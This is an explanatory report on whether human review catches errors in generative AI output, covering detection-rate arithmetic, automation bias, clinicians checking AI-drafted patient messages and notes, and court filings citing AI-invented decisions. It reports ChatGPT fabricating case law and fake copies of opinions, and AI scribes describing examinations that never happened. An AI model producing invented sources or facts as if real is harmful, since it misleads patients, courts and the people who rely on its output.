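# Human review of generative AI output in production: when it is adequate, how to design it and how to test it before launch

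## What human review has to do, and how to tell whether it is enough

Generative AI systems write text, code and records on request. A system is in production when an organisation uses its output for real work rather than in a trial or demonstration. That organisation is the deployer, even if someone else built the system. Deployers commonly rely on people to find mistakes in the output. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), a study of AI systems that work through long tasks, cites a survey of 86 deployed systems across 26 fields in which 74% relied primarily on human evaluation.

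Mistakes in AI output can be hard to see. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) describes a thought experiment in which two analysts receive the same AI draft of a one-page brief, with figures from three companies' financial filings. The brief reads well, but two of its figures are wrong. The first analyst compares the draft with the filings, corrects both figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The second reads the draft, likes it and finishes in six. A sentence with the wrong revenue figure is as grammatical as the same sentence with the right one, so the second analyst could not have noticed the errors from the draft alone.

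Readers tend to treat good writing as a sign of care. This is a reasonable habit between people. *AI as a Partner in Learning about, Doing, and Engaging with Science* (2026) argues that a fluent, confident speaker's reputation suffers when the confidence turns out to be misplaced. An AI system does not face that risk, and developers train it towards answers that readers prefer, so its output tends to sound assured even when the content is wrong. It is less certain that fluency causes reviewers to miss more errors. NEJM Clinician, a medical digest, uses the phrase "fluency trap", but *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, calls the effect plausible and identified no study that tested it directly.

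### Checking, approving and being accountable

A review step is the point in a workflow where a person checks an output and accepts, changes or rejects it. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each output before it takes effect. With a human on the loop, outputs take effect without approval while a person monitors them and can intervene. Approval can stop a wrong letter from being sent, while monitoring can only shorten the time until someone sends a correction. According to a commentary on the legal publishing site Mondaq, using "human review" for both arrangements obscures which risk the review can reduce.

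The same phrase also covers three different activities. Checking means finding out whether the output is right. Approving means authorizing it to take effect. Being accountable means having to explain and justify the result afterwards. One person may do all three, or different people may do them. For example, a clerk may check letters without the power to stop them, a manager may approve them in batches, and a director may be accountable for them, even though neither the manager nor the director read them closely.

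Reviewers can easily slip into approving output without checking it. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of how people oversee AI agents, describes participants who kept prompting and approving actions while checking only whether the result looked plausible or the application ran. Courts may not accept such approvals as human decisions. According to the consultancy BCG, the Court of Justice of the European Union in December 2023 treated credit decisions that people had ostensibly made as effectively automated, because those people routinely relied on an algorithm's score alone.

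Naming an accountable person does not produce a check either. *Don't blame me* (2026) reports that, in an experiment on drone oversight, participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker link between themselves and a crash than participants who had one. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem in organisations, where giving people responsibility for preventing harm without the means to prevent it creates an illusion of control.

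### Counting the errors that escape

An error that passes the review step and takes effect is an escaped error. A short formula gives the expected number:

Escaped errors = N × p × (1 − s × d)

Here N is the number of outputs, and p is the error rate, the share of outputs that contain a material error before review. s is the share of outputs that people review, and d is the detection rate, the share of reviewed erroneous outputs that reviewers catch. The formula assumes that the reviewed outputs are a fair sample of the whole, and that reviewers correct the errors they catch without adding new ones.

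Suppose a deployer uses a model to write 10,000 letters, 2% of them are wrong, and reviewers read every letter and catch 60% of the wrong ones. The reviewers miss 80 of the 200 wrong letters. The deployer then switches to a better model that gets only 0.5% of letters wrong, and the reviewers, who now seldom find an error, catch only 30%. They miss 35 of the 50 wrong letters. The table adds two variations on these figures.

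| Arrangement (10,000 letters) | Wrong before review | Caught | Escaped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% wrong, reviewers catch 60% | 200 | 120 | 80 |
| 0.5% wrong, reviewers catch 30% | 50 | 15 | 35 |
| 0.5% wrong, no review | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| 2% wrong, reviewers catch 30% | 200 | 60 | 140 |

Review became half as effective, but a deployer who counted only escaped errors would think it had improved, because the better model made so few errors that the number escaping fell by more than half. Even without review, the new model would let through fewer wrong letters than the old model did with it. If each letter takes three minutes to read, the reviewers spend 500 hours in both cases, which is about four hours for each error caught under the old model and 33 under the new one. The people who receive the letters are still better off, and a deployer might reasonably decide that 35 escaped errors are tolerable.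 But the reviewers now offer much less protection if the error rate rises again. If it returned to 2%, perhaps because staff started using the system for a new kind of letter, 140 errors would escape.

A deployer therefore needs to estimate the detection rate as well as count the errors discovered. That count is likely to be low because some recipients never notice errors or never complain. Comparing the rejection rate with the expected error rate is a rough first test. In an example from BCG, a company expects 20% of outputs to be wrong and its reviewers flag 5%. Even if every flag is correct, the reviewers catch only a quarter of the errors. The comparison works only if the company knows the error rate independently of its reviewers. A more direct method is to plant known errors and count how many the reviewers find.

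A falling detection rate may reflect a sensible use of time rather than laziness. Lijo models checking as a search in which the chance of finding an existing error within V minutes is 1 − e^(−V/κ), where κ is the average time needed to find it. The worker weighs the time spent checking against the time saved by catching an error, c − R, where c is the minutes lost later if the error escapes and R is the minutes needed to repair it on the spot. Checking saves time on average only while the error rate is above κ/(c − R). With κ at 5 minutes, R at 10 and c at 600, this threshold is about 0.85%.

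Above the threshold, a worker who knows the true error rate lets errors through in 0.85% of drafts, however good the model is. At an error rate of 10%, the best choice is to check for about 12 minutes, which catches about 92% of the errors. At 2%, it is to check for about four minutes, which catches 58%. A better model therefore saves time but doesn't improve quality. In this account, quality improves when it takes less time and expertise to establish whether an output is right.

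A worker who trusts the model too much fares worse. If the true error rate is 10% but the worker believes it is 1%, they spend under a minute checking each draft, and about 8.5% of drafts go out with errors. This appears to save some 12 minutes per draft, but the later consequences of the errors turn the saving into a net loss of more than 33 minutes. On the same figures, the deployer would need to audit 352 drafts without finding an error to be 95% confident that the error rate is below the threshold for leaving drafts unchecked.

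These results depend on their assumptions. With other detection curves, the share of escaped errors no longer stays constant, although over-trust still never improves quality. Lijo tested the predictions on AI reviewers, so we need other evidence about how human reviewers behave.

### What a reviewer needs

The most widely applicable account of the reviewer's position comes from Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, who combine work in computer science, psychology, law and philosophy. They propose that a person oversees a system effectively if and only if that person has:

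- causal power, the ability to make a real difference to the system or its effects;
- epistemic access, sufficient knowledge of the situation and of what to do about it;
- self-control, the ability to decide on an action and carry it through; and
- fitting intentions, a real aim to reduce the risk.

A reviewer who has the first three is morally responsible by their definition, so one who lacks any of them is also hard to blame fairly. All four are matters of degree, and how much is enough depends on the setting.

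For someone who reviews letters, epistemic access means knowing the subject and being able to see the file. Without the file, a reviewer can notice that a letter contradicts itself, but not that a date is wrong. Omissions are even harder to notice because they leave nothing false on the page. BCG observes that systems often present an answer without supporting evidence. The reviewer must then either repeat the research, which cancels the time saved, or accept whatever seems generally correct. When a system does supply evidence, that evidence usually supports the output.

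Time affects several of the conditions. Sterz and colleagues note that a person with seconds to respond may be unable to understand the situation or, in extreme cases, to act at all. Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* reported that under time pressure they put finishing the task ahead of understanding how the AI had produced the output, and that they saw little reason to verify low-stakes work. Even with plenty of time, a reviewer lacks self-control in the sense above if the job is so uneventful that a normal person's mind wanders.

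Reviewers need the authority to reject output in practice as well as in their job description. Sterz and colleagues call powers that only seem to make a difference "pseudo-options", such as a broken stop button or an intervention that everyone else ignores by default. Similarly, if a reviewer is allowed to reject any item but their manager expects several hundred cleared by the end of the day, they have real authority over very few of them.

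A reviewer whose manager also sets output targets is under pressure both to check carefully and to work quickly. Accountability can make reviewers more attentive, but it may make them less so if they have to file a report and defend their decision whenever they override the system. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) tested some of these pressures on 2,784 people recruited online, who checked suggested values for carbon dioxide emissions against tables in company reports. Participants accepted more wrong suggestions when they had to correct each error they flagged. A bonus for good performance had no consistent effect. Participants who were sceptical of AI caught errors more reliably than those who favoured automation, and this attitude predicted performance better than any demographic factor. These were paid online workers on a short task, so the results may not apply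 to professionals who could lose their licence. They do suggest that a deployer should look at how much work a rejection creates before considering incentives.

Following Sterz and colleagues, Gaube and colleagues hold that a person can intervene only with enough understanding and control, but they judge effectiveness by how far oversight reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. A deployer who gives reviewers that understanding and control has reason to expect a high detection rate, but still does not know what the rate is. Gaube and colleagues also distinguish the person who corrects single outputs in real time from those who watch the system's performance over days or weeks. Only someone watching over that longer period is likely to notice if the reviewers' detection rate halves.

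### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept what an automated system proposes and overlook evidence against it. People may act on wrong advice, or miss a problem because the system did not flag it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that the bias persists with new AI tools and that its size appears to vary with the task, the interface and the user's accountability. It is most likely where a system usually works well, because paying attention to something else is then usually sensible.

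The key study with generative AI is *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomised trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of AI training, which covered how to evaluate AI output critically. In the summer of 2025, each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult or ignore recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half the physicians received the recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers deliberately put errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. Assessors who did not know which group a physician was in scored the reasoning. The group with unaltered advice averaged 84.9% and the group with flawed advice averaged 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7).

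The trial shows that bad AI advice can still mislead physicians who have taken a short course in critical evaluation, even when they are free to disregard it. But the trial had no group working without AI, so part of the difference may come from losing good advice rather than following bad advice. The advice also contained errors in half the cases, far more than most deployers would accept.

Experience seems to help reviewers resist wrong suggestions, but only partly. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Among inexperienced readers, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% when the suggestion was right to 19.8% when it was wrong. Among very experienced readers, it fell from 82.3%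 to 45.5%.

Other studies find much less automation bias. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) collected nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. Those four all tested experts on tasks from their own work, and when other studies of this kind did find the bias, it was much weaker. Many of the stronger results came from online workers with no stake in the answer. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists abandoned a correct judgement for wrong AI advice in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%, and AI advice corrected their mistakes in another 29. Time pressure did not change how often they abandoned correct judgements, but it made the resulting errors worse. The 560 assessments include cases in which the advice was right, so the rate when the advice was wrong was higher than 7%. Because results vary this much, a deployer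 cannot assume that a detection rate from the literature holds for its own staff.

### Why rare errors are harder to find

People are also more likely to miss what they are looking for when it is rare. *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005) reported this effect in a laboratory task modelled on baggage screening. According to the summary in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, the miss rate rose four-fold when the share of bags with a target fell from 50% to 1%.

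*If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013) provides the strongest evidence from a workplace, in this case breast cancer screening. Over nine months, the researchers added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal workload of 14 radiologists at an urban hospital, slowly enough that only about 1% of all cases had cancer. The radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. Six of them later read the same 100 images in a single session, where half the cases had cancer, and missed 12%. Seven of the 15 cancers missed in daily work were found by all six in that session. Rarity was not the only difference, because the session was openly a test, but the researchers argue that motivation should, if anything, have been higher in the clinic, where the cases looked like real patients.

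Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 such comparisons from 29 publications. They separated two possible causes: people may become less able to tell a target from its surroundings, or they may demand more evidence before they report one. The increase in the evidence people demanded was large (a standardised effect of 1.80), while the change in their ability was close to zero.

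All of this research concerns images, and applying it to reading letters is an inference. Small studies reported the largest effects, so the average may be too high. The effect was also stronger when participants learned after every trial whether they had been right, and document reviewers seldom get such feedback. Even so, the research is a reason to doubt that p and d in the formula are independent. A fall in detection from 60% to 30% after a better model is introduced would be consistent with these findings.

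Adding a second reviewer may help less than expected. If two reviewers each catch 60% of errors independently, together they catch 84%, and 32 of the 200 wrong letters get through. If both miss the same letters, 80 still get through. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) points out that people who all rarely see errors can make the same mistakes. Mixing known errors into the work is more promising. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) found that planting known targets reduced misses in a letter-search task, though mainly for targets that resembled the planted ones.

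### The work that automation leaves behind

Some of these difficulties are older than AI. In "Ironies of Automation", a paper on industrial control, Bainbridge (1983) observed that when designers automate everything they can, they leave the operator with an arbitrary set of tasks. The operator has to monitor the system, and take over or call for help when it fails. Both tasks need skill, and skill declines without use. Automation may also make the difficult parts of a job harder by removing the easy parts, as Human Factors 101's *The Ironies of Automation* (2020) notes, drawing on the same paper.

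Similarly, a person who drafts a letter learns the case while writing it, whereas a reviewer starts from the finished text and has to learn the case separately. *Ironies of Generative AI* (2024) adds that generative tools can produce more than people can adequately evaluate. Reviewers may also become less skilled over time. In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, Spatola (2026) reports from his own research that people relied more over time on systems that gave them direct answers, and were then less able to detect even obvious errors.

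In *'Like drinking from a firehose'*, a 2026 report from New Zealand, Tate and Yang write that the author of an advanced draft used to do about 80% of the work and the reviewer 20%, but that generative AI has roughly reversed these shares. Someone with little knowledge of a subject can produce a plausible 50-page report in 15 to 30 minutes, which an expert then spends hours reading, correcting and rewriting. Some reviewers said they occasionally let things through because they could not keep up. Tate and Yang also describe burnout and turnover among the experts, whose junior replacements may be more inclined to trust the text and sign it off quickly.

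Their account rests on an industry panel and conversations with organisations, so the 80 and 20 are impressions rather than measurements. The direction is plausible, and the formula shows why it matters. If detection follows the curve in Lijo's model, a reviewer who catches 60% of errors will catch about 37% when given half as long for each letter. Escaped errors among the 10,000 letters then rise from 80 to about 126, with no change in the AI model or the reviewer's competence.

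A deployer cannot predict the review workload from the model's accuracy alone. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without help differed by 0.3 percentage points. Reaching the same reliability target required people to review 29.6% of one system's output and 39.2% of the other's.

### The control as stated, as operated and as evidenced

Auditors have long distinguished between what a control should do, whether it works and the records that would prove it. Mondaq's commentary applies this distinction to AI. The stated control is the sentence in the policy or contract, such as one saying that a person will review all AI-generated letters. The operating control is the arrangement that carries it out: a named, trained reviewer with the relevant file, enough time and the authority to reject the output. The evidence of operation is the record showing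 that the control operated in a particular case or over a period, such as overrides, escalations, test results and notes of what the reviewer considered.

Each can exist without the others. A policy may require approval while the software makes approval automatic. A conscientious reviewer may catch most errors but keep no record of them, so the deployer cannot show that the control worked or find out when it stopped working. The commentary proposes following a control through eight elements: trigger, actor, information, authority, timing, evidence, response and feedback. For the letters, this would mean asking what happens when the supplier changes the model, who notices, and whether anyone uses the reviewers' corrections to improve the system.

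The most common record is the approval log, which is weaker evidence than it appears. An entry may show that someone approved a letter but not what that person looked at. In the formula, a log of 10,000 approvals is evidence that s equals 1, but d remains unknown. If two departments had identical logs and 200 wrong letters each, one could be letting through 80 of them and the other 140.

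## Doctors checking AI-drafted replies to patients

Nearly 90% of US health systems have a patient portal, a website or app through which patients can write to their doctors. Message volume more than doubled during the COVID-19 pandemic and has stayed high, according to *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025). Clinicians often answer messages outside working hours, and hospitals have introduced AI drafting tools to reduce their workload. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* reports that more than 100 health systems use generative AI in clinicians' inboxes.

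These tools work inside the electronic health record. When a patient's message arrives, the system sends it to a language model with instructions and, often, some information from the patient's chart. The model drafts a reply, which the clinician sees below the message. The clinician can send the draft unchanged, edit it first, or ignore it and write a new reply.

Clinicians are well placed to find errors in these drafts because they know medicine, can open the chart and have full authority to discard a draft, though they are usually short of time. They also have information the model lacks. *Use of a Medical Communication Framework to Assess the Quality* (2025) reports that the model at Ohio State University had access to patients' medications but not to their clinic visit notes. Of 139 AI replies to general messages there, 52 had weaknesses in gathering information, such as omitting a useful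 follow-up question.

### A test with four wrong drafts

Biro and colleagues tested how well doctors catch errors in AI-drafted replies to patients, in a simulation published in *npj Digital Medicine* in April 2025. They recruited 20 primary care physicians from 13 clinical sites in the Baltimore-Washington area, according to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. Each physician received 18 patient messages with drafted replies, edited the replies as they saw fit and "sent" them. Four of the drafts contained errors, and the researchers checked whether those errors remained in the sent replies.

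One draft misspelled the name of a medication, and another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination. The other two missed emergencies. One patient had urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The other, a child, had symptoms of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, but the draft gave general advice about stomach viruses.

Between 13 and 15 of the 20 physicians failed to deal adequately with each error. On average, physicians caught about one third of the errors. Only five caught the ketoacidosis error. One physician corrected all four drafts, and the other 19 each sent at least one reply that still contained an error. In a survey afterwards, 75% agreed that the drafts were safe to use, 90% that they were trustworthy and 95% that they were helpful.

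Seven to nine of the physicians (35% to 45%) sent each wrong draft unedited. At least 13 missed each error, so at least four per draft must have edited the text and left the error in place. A hospital that took editing as proof of checking would count those edited replies as successfully reviewed.

The study was small. If five of 20 physicians catch an error, the true detection rate for similar physicians could be from about 11% to 47%, and if seven do, from about 18% to 57%. The study also included only four errors, so the average depends heavily on which ones the researchers chose. Some physicians may have noticed the misspelled drug name and thought it harmless. Because all the physicians worked from drafts, the study cannot show how many would have missed the two emergencies when writing their own replies.

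The simulation's effect on the result is harder to judge. No real patient was at risk, which may have made the physicians less careful, but they also knew that researchers would look at their work. Errors were probably more common than in practice, at 22% of drafts. For comparison, Hu and colleagues report that radiation oncologists judged about 7% of GPT-4's replies to 100 invented messages from cancer patients to pose a risk of severe harm or death. People tend to miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare, so doctors could catch fewer than one third of them in daily work. The study gives a hospital no reason to assume that its doctors catch most errors.

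### What a better model would change

AI models have improved greatly since this study, but it estimated the physicians' detection rate by giving each of them the same four wrong drafts. A better model would lower the error rate instead, and physicians who saw fewer errors might catch a smaller share of them, as in the example of the 10,000 letters.

The kinds of error would change too. A current model is unlikely to misspell a drug's name, but it can still give bad advice if it isn't given the relevant clinic note. Such a reply could be medically sound in general but wrong for the patient, and the physician would have to remember the patient or open the chart to notice the error.

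Researchers can study how doctors respond to a stronger model's mistakes by adding errors to its output. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) used recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1 and deliberately introduced clinically significant errors into three of six cases. As in the study by Biro and colleagues, the researchers set the error rate, so it didn't depend on the model.

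Review may also do harm when the model is better than the person checking it, because that person may reject correct output. In *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, clinicians with AI support included the right diagnosis among their top three in 57.5% of cases, compared with 37.2% for clinicians without it. GPT-5 alone did so in 77.1%. The AI rarely led a clinician to abandon a correct answer. The trial tested diagnosis from written cases, whereas a reply to a patient also depends on facts that may not be in the prompt. Still, the results suggest that a hospital should count the good drafts that reviewers make worse as well as the bad ones they miss.

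### How clinicians use drafts in practice

In live use, clinicians don't use most drafts. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (Mandal and colleagues, 2025) examined the computer logs of 75 healthcare professionals at a large New York health system between October 2023 and August 2024. The logs covered more than 55,000 patient messages, according to NYU Tandon's *New research reveals uptake of AI-powered messaging in healthcare settings*. When the system showed a draft, the professionals started from it 19.4% of the time. That share rose from 12% to about 20% as the hospital refined the instructions to the model.

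Other hospitals had similar results. In the live pilots that Hu and colleagues reviewed, clinicians used 12% of 21,323 drafts at one health system and 20% of 9,621 drafts at another. In a third pilot they used 17.5%, and only 2.6% of the drafts went out with little or no editing. In the simulation, by contrast, more than a third of the physicians sent each wrong draft untouched. Those physicians had to review every draft, while in practice they can skip any draft they don't like.

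Skipping drafts protects patients, and a detection rate does not measure this protection. Suppose that 7% of 1,000 drafts are dangerous and that doctors catch a third of the dangerous ones they work from. If they worked from every draft, about 47 dangerous replies would go out. If they work from only 19.4% of drafts, and 7% of those are dangerous, about nine go out. The real number is probably lower, since a doctor is more likely to discard a bad draft than a good one. This protection will shrink as drafts improve and doctors work from more of them, and the hospital will rely more on doctors' ability to find errors.

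None of these pilots measured that ability. The New York logs recorded whether someone started from a draft, how long the reply took and how many steps it involved, but not whether the final message was right.

The measured time saving was small. In New York, the median response took 331 seconds with a draft and 355 seconds without one, a difference of about 7%. Clinicians chose when to use a draft and may have done so for easier messages, so the draft itself may have saved less than that.

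Clinicians also spend time reading drafts they don't use. TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times* quotes an estimate by the New York researchers that reading a patient's message and its draft takes 135% longer than reading the message alone. Out of 100 replies for which the system offers a draft, about 19 start from it, saving about 470 seconds in total. If clinicians spend more than six seconds on each of the other 81 drafts, they lose the whole saving. The New York system also wrote drafts for the 80% of messages that received no reply, or four for every reply sent. If clinicians look at those too, spending an average of one second on each unused draft cancels the saving. These are rough calculations from medians, but they show why the researchers recommend drafting only for messages where a draft is likely to help.

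Pilots elsewhere did not clearly save time either. One study in Hu and colleagues' review covered 162 clinicians, whose reading and writing times did not change, although their scores for workload and exhaustion fell. In another study, which examined 10,679 replies, physicians with access to drafts spent longer reading, took as long to reply and sent longer messages. The reduction in exhaustion may be worthwhile in itself, but it occurred without a change in time, so a hospital cannot use clinicians' impressions of saved time as a measurement.

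The result was similar for longer documents in *Evaluating an LLM-assisted workflow for clinical documentation*, a small randomised trial at Kyoto University Hospital in early 2025. Seventeen physicians completed discharge documents for six simulated patients, some by editing AI drafts and others by writing from templates. Editing a draft summary took 59 seconds less on average, but the confidence interval ran from 151 seconds less to 32 seconds more. Discharge referrals took longer with the drafts.

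### How much editing a draft saves

In July 2026, Dartmouth researchers presented an analysis of patient messages. Their paper, *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues, 2026), supports a narrower conclusion than the university's announcement. The announcement, *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients*, describes an analysis of 146,000 conversations and reports that physicians may spend more time editing AI drafts than they would spend writing replies themselves.

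The researchers collected 146,000 pairs of patient messages and clinician replies from a rural health system. They used 144,000 to train models and drew their test sets from the remaining 2,000. A program compared each AI draft with a reply that a clinician had written and estimated how much the clinician would have to add and delete. The health system did not use AI drafts for live messages, so no clinician edited a draft during normal work, and nobody measured editing time.

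The researchers tested three small models, Llama3-8B, Aloe-8B and Qwen3-8B, on real messages. For privacy reasons, they tested the commercial models, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-OSS, only on 100 partly synthetic messages. GPT-OSS, which the university's announcement calls ChatGPT, is an OpenAI model with downloadable weights. The developers of the commercial models have since released stronger ones.

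The score is the harmonic mean of precision, the share of the draft that the clinician could keep, and recall, the share of the desired reply that the draft already contains. The formula is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), so a long draft that happens to include the right content still scores badly. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest, at 0.26, with instructions that described what good replies contain. A version of Qwen3-8B that the researchers trained for the task scored 0.25. The researchers interpret these scores as a 25% to 26% reduction in editing.

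That score looks less poor beside the clinicians' own result, which was 0.24 when the researchers used one clinician's reply as a draft for another. The score measures how closely a draft resembles a particular doctor's reply, and doctors answer the same message in different ways. A more capable model might therefore score little better unless it learned each doctor's preferences. A low score is also weak evidence about safety, because a doctor may rewrite a correct draft or accept a wrong one.

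The analysis is more informative about what the drafts lacked. Clinicians asked about symptoms in 36% of their replies, while the small models, without special instructions or training, asked in only 2%. The same models offered a medical assessment in 89% of replies, and clinicians did so in 34%. In the university's example, a 32-year-old woman taking a drug for acid reflux wrote about constant nausea. The AI draft suggested that the medication might require a change in diet, while the physician asked whether she could be pregnant.

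To notice an omission like this missing question, the doctor has to think about the patient's message independently of the draft, which takes much of the effort the draft was supposed to save.

### Error rates in clinical summaries

Doctors also review AI summaries of consultations and patient records. *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025) is often cited for finding that these summaries contain 1.47% hallucinations, meaning statements the source doesn't support, and 3.45% omissions. In the study, GPT-4 wrote 450 notes from transcripts of simulated primary care consultations, using 25 consultations in each of 18 experiments. Fifty doctors helped check the notes sentence by sentence. Two reviewers checked each note, and a senior clinician settled disagreements.

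The two percentages have different denominators. The doctors found hallucinations in 191 of 12,999 sentences in the notes, and omissions in 1,712 of 49,590 sentences in the transcripts. Neither figure is the share of notes with an error. Dividing the counts by the 450 notes gives the average per note, which better reflects what a reviewer faces. The doctors classed an error as major if, left uncorrected, it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment.

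| Measure | Hallucinations | Omissions |
|---|---|---|
| Share of sentences | 1.47% of note sentences | 3.45% of transcript sentences |
| Average per note | 0.42 | 3.8 |
| Average major errors per note | 0.19 | 0.64 |

On average, five of these notes would contain about one major hallucination and three major omissions. Omissions accounted for most of the major errors because they were much more common, even though hallucinations were more likely to be major (44% compared with 17%).

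These averages combine good and bad set-ups. In one experiment, the researchers had the model extract a list of facts before writing the note, and the 25 notes contained 25 major hallucinations and 47 major omissions. With one of the best prompts, 25 notes contained two major hallucinations and no major omissions. Both sets of notes came from the same model, so a deployer cannot take an error rate from a study with a different prompt. The researchers were testing prompts for their own product, so they had an interest in the result, although they published the unfavourable experiments too.

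In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) ran 142 consultations through three commercial AI scribes, which write clinical notes from a conversation, and obtained 565 notes. AI models searched the notes for possible errors, and other AI reviewers tried to refute each one. In 31.3% of notes, the reviewers could not refute at least one error. The share was 43.4% for consultations from the same collection that Asgari and colleagues used. Two of the three products produced notes describing a physical examination after telephone consultations, where none could have taken place.

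Two clinicians separately checked samples of the surviving errors. One upheld 20 of 21 and the other upheld 12 of 12. The products had no access to patient records, which hospitals often provide. Fox and colleagues still found errors in 24.8% of notes after excluding the invented identities and dates that a record might have prevented.

The count also depends heavily on the standard reviewers apply. Fox and colleagues took a sample of suspected errors and changed only the instruction to the AI reviewer. It confirmed 9.3% of them under the strict instruction and 79.0% under the lenient one. Depending on the standard, between 28% and 97% of the sampled notes contained an error. A hospital comparing products therefore needs to apply the same definition of a material error to all of them. Since clinicians sign whole notes, the share of notes with a material error is usually more useful than the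 share of sentences with one.

### Interfaces that help reviewers find errors

Human review can remove most errors when they are easy to see. *For the record*, a 2026 review of tools that turn speech into clinical notes, reports that human review reduced clinically significant errors in speech recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. Speech recognition often produces a word that makes no sense in its sentence, which helps the reader spot the error.

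An interface could give reviewers clues where the text has none. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* proposes several ways to do this in future designs, including warnings when evidence is incomplete and prompts to consider alternatives before accepting a suggestion. The study's comparison of how much physicians relied on wrong suggestions was inconclusive.

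Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, tested an interface that marks possible errors in medical summaries. Red flags mark summary sentences that seem unsupported, and blue flags mark important source sentences that the summary seems to omit. A reviewer looking for omissions can start from the blue flags instead of searching the whole record.

An AI model scores each sentence, and the system flags those that reach a threshold. The researchers set the threshold using documents whose errors are already labeled. They choose a tolerable risk, such as a 15% chance that a summary contains an unflagged hallucination, and set the threshold to stay within it. For omissions, they limit the average share that the system fails to flag. These limits hold only if later documents resemble the ones used to set the threshold. They also depend on the accuracy of the labels, most of which came from another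 AI model that agreed with clinicians slightly less than clinicians agreed with each other.

In a preliminary trial with 75 reviews, clinicians found 50.4% of omissions without the system's flags. With the flags, coverage rose to 79.0% and reviews took no longer, but that figure includes omissions that the system flagged and the clinician did not identify. Clinicians' own detection rose only to 60.3%, which was not a statistically significant increase. The three reviewers were also authors of the paper. Unless the workflow requires reviewers to deal with every flag, 60.3% is the safer estimate for a deployer of what they would catch.

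Requiring that could take a lot of time. For radiology reports, the system flagged about two source sentences per document as possible omissions. For hospital discharge summaries, which draw on several long notes, it flagged an average of 236, or about two thirds of the source text. A clinician checking all of those would have to read most of the original record.

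## Lawyers and judges who relied on invented citations

When lawyers cite an earlier court decision, they give the names of the parties and the volume and page, so anyone with a legal database can look it up in about a minute. This is far easier than searching a patient's record for something a summary left out. Lawyers have also long had a duty to verify what they file, and courts can punish them personally if they don't. Even so, courts keep receiving filings that cite decisions an AI system invented.

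The first widely known case was Mata v. Avianca, a personal injury claim against an airline. Damien Charlotin's public database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, records that the claimant's lawyers used ChatGPT for research and cited at least six decisions that did not exist. When the airline's lawyers and the court challenged the citations, the claimant's lawyers submitted copies of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also written. In June 2023 a federal judge in New York ordered the two lawyers and their firm to pay $5,000 and to write to each judge whose name appeared on an invented opinion. The judge held that existing rules made lawyers responsible for the accuracy of their filings, but did not object to their using AI.

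According to Vaquill, a legal data company, the database listed 2,184 decisions worldwide by 10 October 2026, including 1,492 from the United States. Of the American decisions, 885 concerned people who represented themselves and 587 concerned lawyers. Charlotin includes decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material, and a few in which nobody confirmed the alleged use of AI. Some decisions ended in a warning rather than a penalty. The database omits false citations that nobody noticed, so it cannot be used to estimate how often lawyers fail to check.

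### A court order based on decisions that did not exist

In a Georgia divorce case, a lawyer and a judge missed invented citations, which ended up in a court's order. Judge Watkins (2025) described what happened in *Shahid v. Esaam*, an opinion for the state's Court of Appeals. The wife had asked the trial court to reopen the divorce, arguing that her husband had not looked hard enough for her before serving the papers by public notice. The husband's lawyer filed a response that cited seven decisions, none of which appear to exist. The lawyer should have looked them up before filing. The wife's side could also have checked them, but the appeal opinion mentions no objection at that stage.

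The trial judge then rejected the wife's request in an order that relied on two of the seven decisions. The husband's lawyer appears to have drafted the order, as is common in American trial courts. The judge was therefore a human in the loop, with legal training and full authority to reject the draft. Looking up the two decisions would have exposed the problem. The judge also had reason to check the draft whether or not AI was involved, because it came from one side of the dispute.

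On appeal, the wife pointed out that the two decisions did not exist. Despite this warning, the husband's lawyer filed a brief that ignored the point and cited 15 decisions. Seven of them appear to be invented, and four are real but about something else. The lawyer cited one invented decision to support a request for legal fees that Georgia's courts had ruled out more than 30 years earlier.

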